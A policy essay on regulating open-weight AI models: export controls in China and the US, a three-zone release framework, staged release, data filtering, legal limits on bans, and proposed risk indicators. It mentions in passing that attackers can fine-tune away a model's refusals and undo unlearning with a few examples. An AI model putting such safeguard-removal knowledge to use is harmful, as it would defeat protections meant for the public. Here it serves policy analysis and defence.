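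China's export controls would cover AI models that companies deploy abroad but not access through an app or API, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The American framework, by contrast, reportedly examines closed models and leaves out downloadable ones. The Chinese approach is better suited to the problem that a released model can't be recalled, but its purpose is broader than safety. The commerce ministry mentioned AI that writes malicious software by itself, and it also wants to stop valuable technology from leaving the country.

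Under the draft rules, open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The exemption reflects the impossibility of taking back a published model. It might also reward companies that publish before the rules take effect, unless officials require an earlier check. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, while the draft was still open for public comment.

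Observers disagree about whether Chinese models will stay open. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the flow of open models but does not want to yet. Two weeks before the draft appeared, Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) argued that the most powerful Chinese models were unlikely to stay freely downloadable.

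Webster points out that Beijing could already block a model's release by law or by other means. It allowed Kimi K3 and earlier models, so officials evidently did not consider the risks unacceptable. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both more open source and "security and controllability". Webster finds it plausible that officials will change their minds once open models can seriously threaten Chinese computer networks. Americans and Europeans who want Beijing to be careful may therefore do best to share test results on that danger. In September, China and the United States set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, which could carry such results.

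### Thresholds for models that anyone can change

A developer can measure what its open model does at release, but an attacker may have changed the model within a week. In their framework for Concordia AI and Zhipu, Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open model by the worst that a well-equipped group could make it do, and setting stricter limits than for closed models. If two models are equally good at planning an attack, the open one may be too dangerous to release while the closed one is acceptable, because the closed model's developer can still monitor its users.

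They consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could cope. The same model could therefore be too dangerous this year but acceptable in two years, after hospitals have replaced their old software. In the example of waiting, a year's delay only reveals the danger, but defenders can also use that year to reduce it.

The framework sorts models into three zones:

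| Zone | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Green | Publishes the weights, because even altered versions would pose little risk |
| Yellow | Releases the model in stages or only to approved users, with extra safeguards |
| Red | Holds the model back until it has reduced the risk |

Customer checks, filters and monitoring might be enough for a closed model in the yellow zone, but they don't help after a full open release. Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat their tests after any important change to the model, and to review whether several acceptable releases have added up to an unacceptable risk.

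This is the most useful set of rules written for open models, and it matters that a leading Chinese developer helped write it. But Zhipu decides for itself which zone its models belong in, and the framework relies on a "holistic judgment" rather than a separate pass mark for each factor. Two honest developers could put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could choose the green zone. A government could reduce this problem by asking an independent tester to confirm the zone before release.

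### Responses short of a ban

Ordinary tests of an open model are not enough, because someone may be able to train away its refusals. Testers need the weights so they can try this themselves. If the altered model still can't help with a dangerous task, that is much more reassuring than a refusal from the original model. But testers can't try every possible change, and an attacker with more money or patience might get further.

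Releasing a model in stages lets the developer learn from real users while it can still change the model or keep it closed. The developer can start with selected security teams, then open an API, and publish the weights last. Zhipu gave two weeks of early access to GLM-5.3, which was too short for most defenders, but commercial pressure makes a stage of several months unlikely unless competitors wait too.

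Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, since an attacker can't reactivate something the model never learned. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Across several studies, filtering worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests.

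Someone can get around filtering by giving the model the missing information, for example by letting it search a collection of scientific papers. They still have to find the right papers, so some of the difficulty remains. Making a finished model forget what it has learned is less reliable. Tse and colleagues report that researchers reversed the effects of leading methods for doing this by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

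Better defences help whether an attacker uses an open model, a closed model, a stolen model or no AI at all. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether an order includes part of a dangerous virus. Software makers can install fixes automatically, and governments can pay for repairs at hospitals that can't afford them. But these measures take time and money, and some harms, such as sexual deepfakes, have no good defence.

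The best response depends on the danger. Filtering works better against biological threats than against hacking, where giving defenders time is more useful. Delaying the release of the newest models does little against surveillance.

### Obstacles to a ban

In the United States, a ban might violate freedom of speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are different because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers, but people do publish and study them. Vagle considers the question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system from the start. A narrow rule with a published standard, a short deadline for officials and a right of appeal would be easier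 to defend in court than a general ban.

A ban in one country also leaves foreign developers free to publish. NTIA thought restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries. Without that agreement, Americans would lose their own open models while attackers downloaded Chinese ones. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether governments could enforce a ban at all, and what it would mean for countries that want to control their own technology.

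As of October 2026, the United States had neither banned Chinese open models nor put their developers on its main trade blacklist over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, technical barriers to distillation and support for American competitors. Purchase bans protect government offices from flawed or untrustworthy models but don't stop criminals from using them.

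Export controls can be blunt even when they work. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The government got both closed models withdrawn worldwide with a single letter, but that letter would have had almost no effect on existing users if Anthropic had already published the weights.

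Khawam thinks controls can still work on open models if governments apply them at the right points. One is computing power. Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence for certain advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with a Chinese parent, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule could slow the training of new Chinese models and make the largest existing ones harder to run, but it can't stop anyone from running a small model on a laptop.

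Governments could also act through the websites that share models. NTIA suggested that a government could require these sites to remove restricted weights or limit who may download them. Determined people would still pass copies to each other, but casual users would have more trouble finding them. Removal is therefore more promising against people who use adapted models to make sexual deepfakes, who often have little skill, than against a military laboratory.

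These obstacles weaken the case for a general ban much more than the case for delaying a particular release. Ordering a developer to wait two months for a test restricts less speech, takes less away from users and is easier to reverse than a ban. But a government can't enforce either measure against developers beyond its reach, so both still require cooperation with China.

### An indicator for each area of concern

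The indicators and thresholds in this table are the author's proposals, not official policy. Cyberattacks have their own row because they have become the most urgent test of openness.

| Area of concern | What to measure | Who could measure it | Result that should change policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Recovered weapons whose guidance software matches a published model | Weapons investigators and the UN | Two attacks within two years by groups or countries with no other likely source |
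| Cyberattacks | Months between the first closed and the first open model to complete the same simulated attack | Government AI testers and cyber security agencies | A gap shorter than the time in which 90% of hospitals and utilities install urgent fixes |
| Social control | Governments without their own AI industry that monitor private messages with an open model | Journalists, human rights groups and AI companies | Confirmed use in three countries |
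| Complex autonomous systems | Share of organisations whose main AI system and backup rely on the same base model | Regulators of banks, hospitals and power companies | More than a quarter of the organisations in any one sector |

The cyber indicator gives the clearest warning because testers can measure it before anyone is hurt. If the gap became too short, governments should require developers to give defenders access to the most capable models first, and to publish the weights only after defenders have had enough time to install the fixes. AISI already measures the gap. Cyber security agencies would need to add regular figures on how long hospitals and utilities take to install fixes, and a government could start collecting these now without any new rule on AI.

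Military cases will always come to light after the harm. Two confirmed attacks would justify removing ready-made targeting models from public websites and controlling the sale of the chips and drone parts that the attackers used, but not withholding general models, which have many other uses. Cases involving the United States or China should not count, because their armed forces have other ways to get a model.

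If monitoring finds that AI is being used for social control, the best response would also be measures that don't target the newest models. Governments could restrict exports of equipment that intercepts messages and fund tools that keep journalists' conversations private. A case should count as confirmed only if there is evidence that officials used the system, since police and suppliers often exaggerate in announcements and tenders.

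The last indicator also applies to closed models. If too many hospitals had a main system and a backup built on the same model, their regulator could require them to use a different backup and practice switching to it every year. Some companies won't know which model their supplier built on, so the regulator would need the power to ask the supplier.

The exact thresholds are open to argument. Three attacks might be better than two, and a quarter may be too high for power companies. Governments should publish the thresholds before the results arrive, so that they can't change them later to suit a decision they have already made. They should also publish how many cases they examined. Finding no match to a published model in three drones would mean very little, but finding none in 3,000 would be good news.
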